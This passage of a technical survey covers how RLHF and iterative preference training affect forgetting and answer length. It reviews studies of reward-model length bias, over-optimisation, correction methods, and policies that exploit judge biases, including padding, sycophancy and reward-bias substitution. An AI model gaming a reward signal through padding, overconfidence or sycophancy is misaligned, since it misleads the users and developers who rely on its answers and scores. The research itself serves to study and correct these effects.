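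They tested the link between distance and forgetting by taking a small network trained to classify both digits and pictures of clothing, then training it further on digits alone. The KL divergence on the digits, KL(old ‖ new), explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. For the language models, the figure was 71%. When they chose the supervised labels to minimize the divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

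The proof concerns KL(new ‖ old), but the best predictor was KL(old ‖ new). This matters little for the digits, where KL(new ‖ old) explained 93%, but the two can differ greatly in a large model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal structure but learned the new task more slowly.

The source of the examples seems to matter more than the algorithm. According to *Retaining by Doing* (2025), imitating answers that the model wrote before training still causes severe forgetting, but regenerating the answers at the start of each pass through the data reduces it. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to the pretraining mix, replaying the model's own answers to earlier tasks. On one sequence of tasks, this cut the average loss on earlier tasks from 13.9 points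 to 0.65.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that supervised fine-tuning need not cause much forgetting. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of examples per update. On the tool task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored 1 point less than with the most successful settings but retained 9 points more on its old abilities. Developers who choose settings only by the score on the new task would miss this trade-off.

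This weakens the claim about on-policy training but doesn't refute it. Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied their settings and compared the best trade-offs. Joshi and colleagues mostly compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen the right answer corrects the model's own attempts. After careful tuning, the two methods had similar results on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

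InstructGPT shows that on-policy reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not always prevent losses on other tasks. Its scores on SQuAD, DROP and translation ended up well below those of the supervised model. The type of reward may be the reason. An answer checker gives no extra reward once the answers are right, while a reward model can keep giving higher scores for a more pleasing style.

### Lost skills and lost language

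InstructGPT without the pretraining mix scored 18 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD, but its language did not deteriorate. Contractors liked its replies about as much as those of the version with the mix, and clearly preferred both to GPT-3's. In the translation game, by contrast, the sender's English deteriorated while the German translations improved.

Common tests can miss a loss of readable language because many of them don't assess the model's prose. A multiple-choice test may only check which option the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that had begun to explain itself in private shorthand could keep its full score. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, scores on such tests stayed fairly stable even when settings were too aggressive. Most of the damage appeared on tasks that required writing, such as code or solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers could not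 tell whether the model had lost the knowledge or only the ability to express it, and they suggest testing the same knowledge in both multiple-choice and written form.

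## Why chat models trained on human preferences write longer answers

Greater length is the best-documented change in style that reward models encourage. Longer answers usually stay grammatical and on topic, so this drift looks milder than the broken English of the translation game. It is also harder to judge, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader wanted. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length. The study used small models from the first Llama generation, so its figures describe the reward models of that time.

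### From a mild lean to a strong one

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. It gives each answer a number r, and the standard formula turns the two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the network so that people's actual choices become as probable as possible.

In WebGPT, a set of questions with answers that people compared in pairs, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, or by odds of 1.26 to 1. A reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would best fit these comparisons by making the longer answer's reward higher by log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. This gap correctly reflects a weak tendency, but it favours the longer answer on every question, so training for reward pushes towards length every time. With the KL penalty coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and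 colleagues used, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300.

Reward models measure more than length, but sometimes not much more. One that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT data matched human preferences on 61.5% of unseen pairs, only six points better than always picking the longer answer. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

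To find out why, they tracked the reward gap for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned almost nothing from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most of the cases the model got confidently wrong. A small number of easy pairs may therefore have taught the model to rely on length. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate.

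### Where the reward gain came from

Singhal and colleagues started with 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already had supervised fine-tuning. They trained reward models on three datasets and used each model for reinforcement learning. Besides WebGPT, they used Stack, which ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a language model wrote both replies after being prompted for a better one and a worse one.

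| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, they sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin, they subtracted the old model's average reward from the new model's, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Suppose 100-token answers scored 0 before training and 0.02 after it, while 230-token answers scored 0.80 before and 0.82 after. A model whose answers grew from 100 tokens to 230 would gain 0.82 in total but only 0.02 at a fixed length, which are the two gains they found on WebGPT.

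The 2% is less precise than it looks because few of the old model's answers were near 230 tokens, so most bins held answers from only one of the two models. A run with a stronger KL penalty produced shorter answers, whose lengths overlapped more with those of the old ones, and 15% of its gain remained when answers of equal length were compared. On Stack, the old answers were already close to the limit of 256 tokens, which left little room to gain reward by writing more. The calculation also attributes to length the effect of everything that comes with it, including any useful information in the extra sentences.

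Some of the extra sentences were clearly padding. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the WebGPT model at first gave one sentence about muscle memory. After reinforcement learning, it went on to discomfort, safety, personal choice, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that staying in bed was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

### A reward for length alone

If the learned reward mostly measures length, a reward that measures only length should do nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this with

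R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

which is highest when an answer reaches the target length L, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. They compared the results with answers from the supervised model, using a panel of OpenAI models as a stand-in for human judges. They also tried sampling eight answers from the supervised model and keeping the longest.

| Wins against the supervised model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
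| Learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. Language models used as judges often favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens but won less often than answers from the policy trained for length, which averaged 118.

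Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference, because it discourages repetition more than it discourages added description. Without the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and won less often. On this account, the penalty did little to prevent wordiness but improved the quality of the extra text.

### What the remedies cost

The team then tried to stop answers from getting longer, either by changing the reinforcement learning or by changing the data used to train the reward model. Each cell gives the average answer length in tokens and how often the judges preferred the answers over those from standard training. A dash means no result was reported for that combination, usually because the reward did not rise during training.

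| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard training | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL coefficient tripled | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rewards rescaled batch by batch | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| No updates from long answers | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Preferences balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
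| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

Tripling the KL coefficient nearly halved the length of the WebGPT answers but lost more than half of the improvement over the supervised model. On RLCD it did not shorten the answers. The remedy that lost the least improvement on WebGPT was rescaling the rewards, which cut the average answer to 128 tokens while the judges still preferred those answers 49% of the time.

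Balancing the data means deleting pairs until, for every size of length difference, the longer answer wins as often as it loses. On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but without length to go by, the reward model learned almost nothing. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, when guessing would give 50%. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing.

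Stack was the exception. Its reward model lost eight points of accuracy but still reached 61.9%, and the policy trained on it wrote shorter answers than it had before reinforcement learning. The judges preferred these shorter answers to the standard ones 57% of the time. Technical answers may have other features that are easy to learn, such as whether they contain working code.

Adding mismatched pairs was a milder change. These pairs rank an answer to the given question above an answer to a different question, so the network has to take the question into account. This roughly halved the correlation with length on WebGPT and slightly raised accuracy, but did not reliably shorten the policy's answers.

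The type of preference matters too. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so judgements of harmlessness can favour shorter answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on such judgements, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and the policy's answers did not get longer.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Length bias is one example of over-optimisation, in which a policy raises its measured reward so far that the quality the reward stands for begins to fall. Human ratings are too expensive to track this closely over a whole training run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the proxies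 and could score every policy with both the gold model and its proxy.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had about the same a but a smaller b, so a policy could move much further before its gold score began to fall. For example, halving b moves the peak from d ≈ 2.7 to d ≈ 20 if a/b was 2 to begin with. A larger policy did not reach its peak noticeably sooner than a smaller one.

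Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it fits the WebGPT results, where tripling the KL coefficient gave answers that fell between the supervised model's and those from the standard coefficient in both length and win rate.

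Gao and colleagues did not study length separately. A proxy that rewards length without limit could produce their curve, since extra sentences often help readers only up to a point. But their method would miss any length bias in the gold model, because the proxies would learn it from the gold model's labels and both scores would rise together.

Direct Preference Optimization has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to win rates judged by GPT-4. A correction for length changed the trade-off between win rate and distance, but it didn't prevent the later decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length.

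### Reward models corrected for length

Balancing the data throws away pairs, so later methods try to keep all the pairs and remove length's influence on the reward model instead. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two networks together and combined their scores to predict people's choices. The main network had 7 billion parameters and the other had 560 million. The smaller network had a higher learning rate and received inputs with random noise added, so it could pick up crude features like length but little meaning. When it already predicts a choice from length, training pushes the main network less towards that shortcut. The team then discarded the small network and used only the main one for reinforcement learning.

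Other methods subtract a fixed amount of reward per token, which assumes the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. A per-token penalty that is right for short answers would therefore be too high for long ones.

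Their method replaces the straight line with the fitted curve. The reward model learns to match people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve's predictions, and the small network refits the curve every few steps. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% to 69.8%), whereas balancing had lowered it by nine points on WebGPT.

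Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs and trained a policy on the new labels. With the ordinary reward model, the policy wrote answers of 254 tokens, which beat the supervised model's answers 61.7% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge. With a straight-line penalty, the answers were 227 tokens long and won 62.9% of the time, and with the fitted curve they were 174 tokens long and won 67.3% of the time. Here the shorter answers won more often, so reducing length did not visibly lower quality.

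By 2026, some reward models had the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics in *One Bias After Another* (2026). Each model had to score a correct solution above a wrong one, with the correct solution written in either about 170 words or about 480. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but usually picked it when it was verbose. Several newer models picked the correct solution less often when it was verbose, so a concise wrong answer could score higher than a verbose correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

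The direction of the length bias can also depend on the prompts. One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gave lower scores to wordy mathematics answers, but its scores rose with length on a general test set (correlation 0.27).

Fein and colleagues corrected the models without retraining them. They recorded a reward model's internal activity on verbose and concise versions of the same solutions and took the average difference as a direction, p. For any new answer with activity h, they then computed the reward from

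h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. In the older model, this reduced the correlation with length on the general test set from 0.61 to 0.07. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on that set went from 70.1% to 69.3%.

All five reward models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in picking it fell by about 23% on average. They scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers.

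### A length penalty with side effects

The bias against hedging may help explain the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Fein's, produced with their length penalty. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using the Skywork reward model described above, and deducted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. To measure confidence, they had the model answer trivia questions and state the probability that each answer was right.

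| | Before RLHF | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Without a penalty, the answers grew by only 12 tokens, far less than in 2023. The short run may explain this, but we would also expect little growth if the reward model had little length bias left. The penalty therefore prevented only a small increase in length, while causing a larger problem.

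The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that increase and higher confidence for the other four. The model's confidence also became a poorer guide to which of its answers were right. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, but the whole interval lies below the accuracy without a penalty.

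Lamparth and colleagues call such a shift from one rewarded feature to another "reward bias substitution". Under a length penalty, a model can shorten its answers by cutting hedges, which the reward model already gave lower scores. This explanation fits the rise in confidence, but the team did not test whether the reward for confidence caused it. It explains the loss of knowledge less directly. Alternatively, the penalty may have been strong enough to damage the model's answers in general, although the steady multiple-choice scores count against this.

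### Why a fixed test set misses the change

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but a policy trained with it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a curve to reward and length and subtracts it from the reward. Across a test set, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. They then had a model write 64 answers to each prompt and used the reward models to pick the best. Among answers to the same prompt, the correction slightly increased the average size of the correlation, from 0.10 to 0.12. Only this correlation affects which answer is picked, because each answer is compared only with others to the same prompt. With one of the reward models, the correction also lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers to mathematics problems from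 71.5% to 67.9%.

They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set can rule out such failures. The proof uses a simplified setting, which can be described in terms of length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations. The faulty reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. On a test set where the three are uncorrelated, the correction looks perfect because the reward no longer depends on length, while its dependence on confidence and accuracy is unchanged.

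In the answers that the reference model writes, however, the three may be correlated. Let c be the correlation of length with confidence among those answers, and q its correlation with accuracy. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained policy's averages as follows:

change in confidence = −c/β

change in accuracy = −q/β

Suppose the model's longer answers hedge more (c = −0.5) and are more often right (q = 0.5). With β = 1, the correction raises confidence by half a standard deviation and lowers accuracy by the same amount. If the longer answers are instead less often right (q = −0.5), the correction raises accuracy. The test set gives identical results in both cases, even with the true quality of every answer in it, because it contains no information about the reference model's own answers.

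Lamparth and colleagues propose checking the correction by using both the original and the corrected reward model, either to train a policy or to pick the best of many samples, and comparing the resulting answers. Developers should measure quality independently of the reward model, along with features that the correction did not target, including at least confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They should repeat this with two reference models from different families and report how much the correction changed the spread of the rewards, because changing the spread acts like changing β.

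Sycophancy is on the list because it also correlates with length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who asked whether they had behaved badly. Other readers had judged these people to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so penalising length could encourage sycophancy. However, the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues used did not clearly change it.

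None of the 30 published methods surveyed came with all of this evidence. The check can detect substitution only into features that someone has thought to measure. It also needs a trustworthy measure of quality, which is hardest to get for the open-ended answers that RLHF is meant to improve.

### Length that readers want

These methods mostly treat length as an error to remove, but Singhal and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both accept that some of the extra length may be useful. People often rate a thorough explanation above a brief one, and some prompts ask for detail. In one WebGPT example, the supervised model's whole answer was the false claim that a magnet could separate paper cups from plastic cups. After reinforcement learning, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why the other options would not work, though its answer was much longer than necessary.

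Lamparth and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of prompts for which annotators favoured the longer answer. Balancing the data by length more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on those prompts, as did scoring length and quality separately. The right length depends on the question, so a correction based only on token count will remove useful detail from some answers as well as padding from others.

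## Length growth in models trained on their own judged answers

Singhal and colleagues measured length growth over a single training run. Several teams have since trained chat models in rounds, using each round's model to write the training answers for the next. Either the model itself or a separate preference model, often much smaller, ranks the answers, so the teams don't need new human preferences. Answers usually got longer over the rounds, and in one experiment they reached nearly three times the length of GPT-4's.

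### The loop and its loss

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used a typical version of the loop:

1. The current model writes five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts.
2. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares the answers in pairs and gives each one an average score.
3. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest score becomes the rejected one.
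4. The model trains on these pairs.
5. The trained model starts the next round with new prompts.

The usual training step is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It puts the formula for the reward under a KL penalty, β · log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + β · log Z, into the standard formula for preferences, where log Z cancels. This leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(w)/ρ(w)) − log(π(l)/ρ(l))])

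Here w is the chosen answer, l is the rejected one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model, and it falls as that gap shifts in favor of the chosen answer. It can therefore fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops proportionally more.

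### How a small preference compounds

Each round of training usually uses the model from the start of that round as its reference, as in the Adversarial Taboo training, so nothing limits how far the model can drift from the original over many rounds.

In a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives a long answer 10% of the time and a short one otherwise, and the judge prefers the long answer only 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. With β = 0.1, each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of a long answer by e, or about 2.7.

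| | Long answers | KL from the previous round's model, nats | KL from the original model, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | – | 0 |
| Round 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Round 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Round 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.0 |

If the original model had remained the reference, the share would have stayed at 23% however many rounds followed.

Real loops can amplify the preference further. The loss usually counts the answer the judge ranks higher as a win, however small the margin, so if two answers are otherwise equal, the longer one can win every time instead of 52.5% of the time. Each round also draws its candidates from the latest model, so they can be longer than any answer the original model was likely to write. A fixed dataset limits candidates to the length of its longest answer.

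### Longer answers in successive rounds

*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 study, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model judge its own answers. According to figures collected by Wu and colleagues, the model's average answer grew from 1,092 characters in the first iteration to 1,552 in the second and 2,552 in the third. These figures come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from quality.

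Answer length grew much more in an experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), reported in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with a 34-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The first round used existing answers from other models, and later rounds used the model's own. Without a length penalty, the average answer grew from 1,376 characters before training to about 5,600 after three rounds. GPT-4's answers averaged about 2,050 characters.

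One of the longest answers explains why the moon is visible during the day. It lists six factors, summarises them, adds two more paragraphs, and then gives a "step-by-step breakdown" that repeats several of the factors, followed by a second summary in bullet points. An answer about teaching a cat French was still introducing a new example when it reached the token limit. Both answers are in fluent English, so a measure of grammar would not have detected the problem.

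### The length-controlled win rate

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval, meant to correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the model, the question and the difference in length between the two answers. They then set the length difference to zero and average the model's predicted chance of winning across all questions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4's.

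After three rounds without a length penalty, Liu and colleagues' model had a raw win rate of 57.6% and a length-controlled win rate of 45.5%. Those are odds of about 1.36 and 0.83, so by this correction, length multiplied the model's odds of winning by about 1.6.

The table compares these figures with results from two other tests that GPT-4 models judge. Arena-Hard gives a win rate on 500 difficult user questions, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

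| | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no length penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

The model with 5,600-character answers had a much higher length-controlled rate than the model after one round, but scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The length correction removes the judge's average reaction to length, but it doesn't penalize extra reading time or repetition that the judge overlooks. It is also less reliable when nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than GPT-4's, because the regression must then estimate results at a length the model rarely writes.

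### A length term in the loss

Liu and colleagues controlled the growth by adding the difference in length to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β · gap + α · (|w| − |l|))

The gap is the expression in square brackets in the DPO loss, |w| and |l| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens, and α was 0.02. At the start of a round, the model and its reference are the same, so the gap is zero. If the chosen answer is then 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term is 0.02 × 100 = 2 and σ(2) is 0.88. The strength of the update is proportional to 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the strength is 0.88, about seven times as much. The judge still decides which answer to favour, but the model learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

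The first round had no length penalty because the answers were not yet too long. Answers averaged 2,058, 1,938 and 2,045 characters over the three rounds. The final raw win rate was 7 points lower than in training without the penalty, and the final length-controlled win rate was 5 points higher.

The loss was clearer in school mathematics. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of word problems, rose from 72.0% before training to 73.7% after the first round, then fell to 65.8% after the third. The drop coincided with both the introduction of the length penalty and the switch to the model's own answers. Wu and colleagues saw a similar fall on the same test, from 41.9% to 32.3%, after three rounds of DPO with no length penalty, so the penalty may not be the cause.

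The penalised model's answer about the moon is shorter and avoids the repetition, with one list and one summary. But it wrongly claims that the moon is easiest to see in daytime when it is close to new, so the explanation is still unreliable.

### Why a model's own answers may increase length

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a model's answers can grow longer after a single round of training on its own writing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO, using PairRM to rank the answers. The trained model's replies averaged 1,623 characters when other models had written the training answers, and 2,198 when Mistral had written them for the same prompts. The length-controlled win rate also rose, from 20.8% to 23.7%.

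Shen and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are too similar for a judge to rank accurately. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the chosen and rejected answers had an average similarity of 0.86 when Mistral wrote both, compared with 0.64 when other models wrote them. Mistral also gave its own chosen and rejected answers almost the same probability per token. DPO still has to widen the gap in probability between the two answers in each pair. They argue that this makes the updates too large and leads to long, less informative answers. Repeating the process with new answers each round makes the problem worse.

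This explains why the training signal might be noisy, but noise alone would not favour longer answers. If two answers are nearly equal in quality, though, even a slight preference for length may decide which one wins.

A result from Wu and colleagues complicates that account. Training a Mistral model on PairRM's rankings made its answers longer, even though PairRM's top picks were shorter than average. When PairRM picked the best of 16 answers from the model before this training, its picks averaged 1,529 characters, while the model's ordinary answers averaged 1,676. The rejected answers may have been shorter still, which could have taught the model to avoid short answers.

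Shen and colleagues' method, Agreement-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization (AIPO), changes how the loss uses the reference model:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π(l)) − (1 + α) · log(ρ(w)/ρ(l))])

With α = 0 this is ordinary DPO. A positive α requires a larger gap when the reference model already gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and a smaller gap when it did not. Longer answers usually have lower total probability, so AIPO often weakens the updates from pairs in which the longer answer was chosen. This loosely resembles a length penalty (the correlation between the log-probability difference and the length difference was −0.47). AIPO also adds a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, which keeps that answer's probability from falling.

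SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length to avoid favouring long answers. When models were trained repeatedly on their own judged answers, however, SimPO produced much longer answers than the other methods compared. A correction designed for a fixed dataset may therefore fail when the model keeps writing new training data.

### SPPO and a target for each answer

Wu and colleagues propose a different loss, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). It sets a target for each answer separately:

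loss = [log(π(y)/ρ(y)) − η · (P(y) − ½)]²

P(y) is the average chance that answer y beats the answers the model sampled in that round, and η sets the size of the change in y's probability. That probability should stay the same if y wins half the time, rise if it wins more often and fall if it wins less often. If every update is exact, the average of the policies from all the rounds approaches one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

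The comparison covers SPPO, DPO and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), all starting from the same Mistral model. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Each cell gives the average answer length in characters and the length-controlled win rate. Before training, the model's answers averaged 1,676 characters and its win rate was 17.1%.

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
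|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,723, 23.8% | 2,028, 24.2% | 2,189, 22.3% |
| IPO | 1,693, 23.8% | 2,660, 21.1% | 2,760, 20.1% |
| SPPO | 1,855, 24.8% | 2,019, 26.9% | 2,163, 28.5% |

Only SPPO improved in every iteration. Wu and colleagues describe its growth in length as more moderate than DPO's, but their figure for DPO, 2,736 characters, comes from another team's model. In their own DPO run, the final answers were only 26 characters longer than SPPO's. SPPO seems to have improved the answers more for a similar increase in length.

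PairRM ranked IPO's final model above SPPO's, but SPPO had the higher win rate when GPT-4 was the judge. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward longer text.

SPPO's answers also grew less when P(y) came from only the chosen and rejected answers instead of all five. Their average length was 1,961 characters after three iterations, and the length-controlled win rate was 28.3%, almost the same as before. Each answer's average includes a comparison with itself, which counts as one half, so P(y) can't exceed 0.75 with two answers but can reach 0.9 with five. The smaller targets may explain the slower growth.

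Shen and colleagues compared AIPO with SPPO on three models. AIPO had higher length-controlled win rates on all three, but its answers were shorter only on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where they averaged 1,977 characters to SPPO's 2,066. With Mistral, AIPO's answers averaged 2,423 characters and SPPO's 2,163. They also found that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length.

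### Penalties for leaving the original model

SPPO has no penalty for moving away from the original model. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran it for up to nine iterations and found that its length-controlled win rate peaked at the third. They then compared several kinds of penalty added to the SPPO loss, all measured from the original model in every round.

A stronger forward penalty, KL(original ‖ policy), gave shorter answers and a lower win rate, while a stronger reverse penalty, KL(policy ‖ original), gave longer answers and a higher raw win rate. The forward result makes sense because that penalty grows when the policy stops producing answers that the original model often wrote, which tended to be shorter. The reverse result is harder to explain, because pulling a policy towards a model that writes 1,676 characters on average should not obviously make its answers longer.

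How Tang and colleagues calculated the penalties may have contributed. They estimated the penalties from five sampled answers per prompt, and they had to limit extreme values to keep the forward version stable. These estimates may not behave like the exact divergences.

For Mistral, the best penalty combined forward and reverse KL. After three iterations, its length-controlled win rate was 35.4%, compared with 28.5% for SPPO without a penalty. Its answers averaged 2,286 characters, 123 more than SPPO's. Reverse KL alone reached 34.2% and made the answers to a given prompt more varied. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, forward KL shortened answers only slightly. Reverse KL alone worked best there, raising the length-controlled win rate from 38.8% to 43.7%.

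The penalty improved win rates because PairRM was the judge in training and GPT-4 was the judge in the test. Keeping the policy closer to the original model limits how far it can exploit PairRM's mistakes. That can improve answers by GPT-4's standards, even if they don't get shorter.

### A model that writes its own questions

In the loops so far, the prompts came from existing datasets or from the model imitating them. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead had a single 3-billion-parameter Llama model write its own prompts in a game against itself. The model plays both the Challenger, which writes an instruction, and the Solver, which writes several answers. A reward model scores the answers. The Solver is rewarded for high scores, and the Challenger is rewarded when the average score is low.

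Both players have a KL penalty measured from the original model. It discourages the Challenger from writing meaningless strings that any Solver would score poorly on. Even with the penalty, some runs eventually degenerated into nonsense, and with one older reward model the Solver learned to answer most questions in Python. In Adversarial Taboo, the players' opposing interests seemed to protect the language because neither player gained from a private code. Here they caused a different problem, because the Challenger can win by writing instructions that nobody could answer well.

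Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second reward for quality. The original model scores each instruction and its answer, giving one point for each of seven criteria, such as whether the instruction is clear and whether the answer is concise and well organised. Both players receive this score, which rewards both for a sensible exchange. This let the team continue training without the collapse.

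A GPT-4o judge compared the trained models with the original Llama on AlpacaEval questions. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9% of comparisons, and the model trained through self-play with the quality reward won 40.6%. Ties count separately, so the original model would win about 33% of comparisons against itself. Further self-play after ordinary reinforcement learning raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1% with the quality reward, but lowered it to 40.0% without it. Kuba and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so it is unclear whether the request for concise answers prevented padding.

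### Whether an opponent discourages padding

Padding might earn less reward if an opponent could point it out to the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories. Two copies of the model defended different answers, and each could read the other's first speech before writing its second. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer. For comparison, the team also trained "consultants" that argued for one answer with no opponent.

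After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultants' speeches contained 70% fewer quotes, though this change varied so much that it was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated quotes from the first. This suggests that debate training encouraged models to use evidence, while training without an opponent encouraged repetition. These measures cover only quotations, so they don't show whether debate made speeches shorter.

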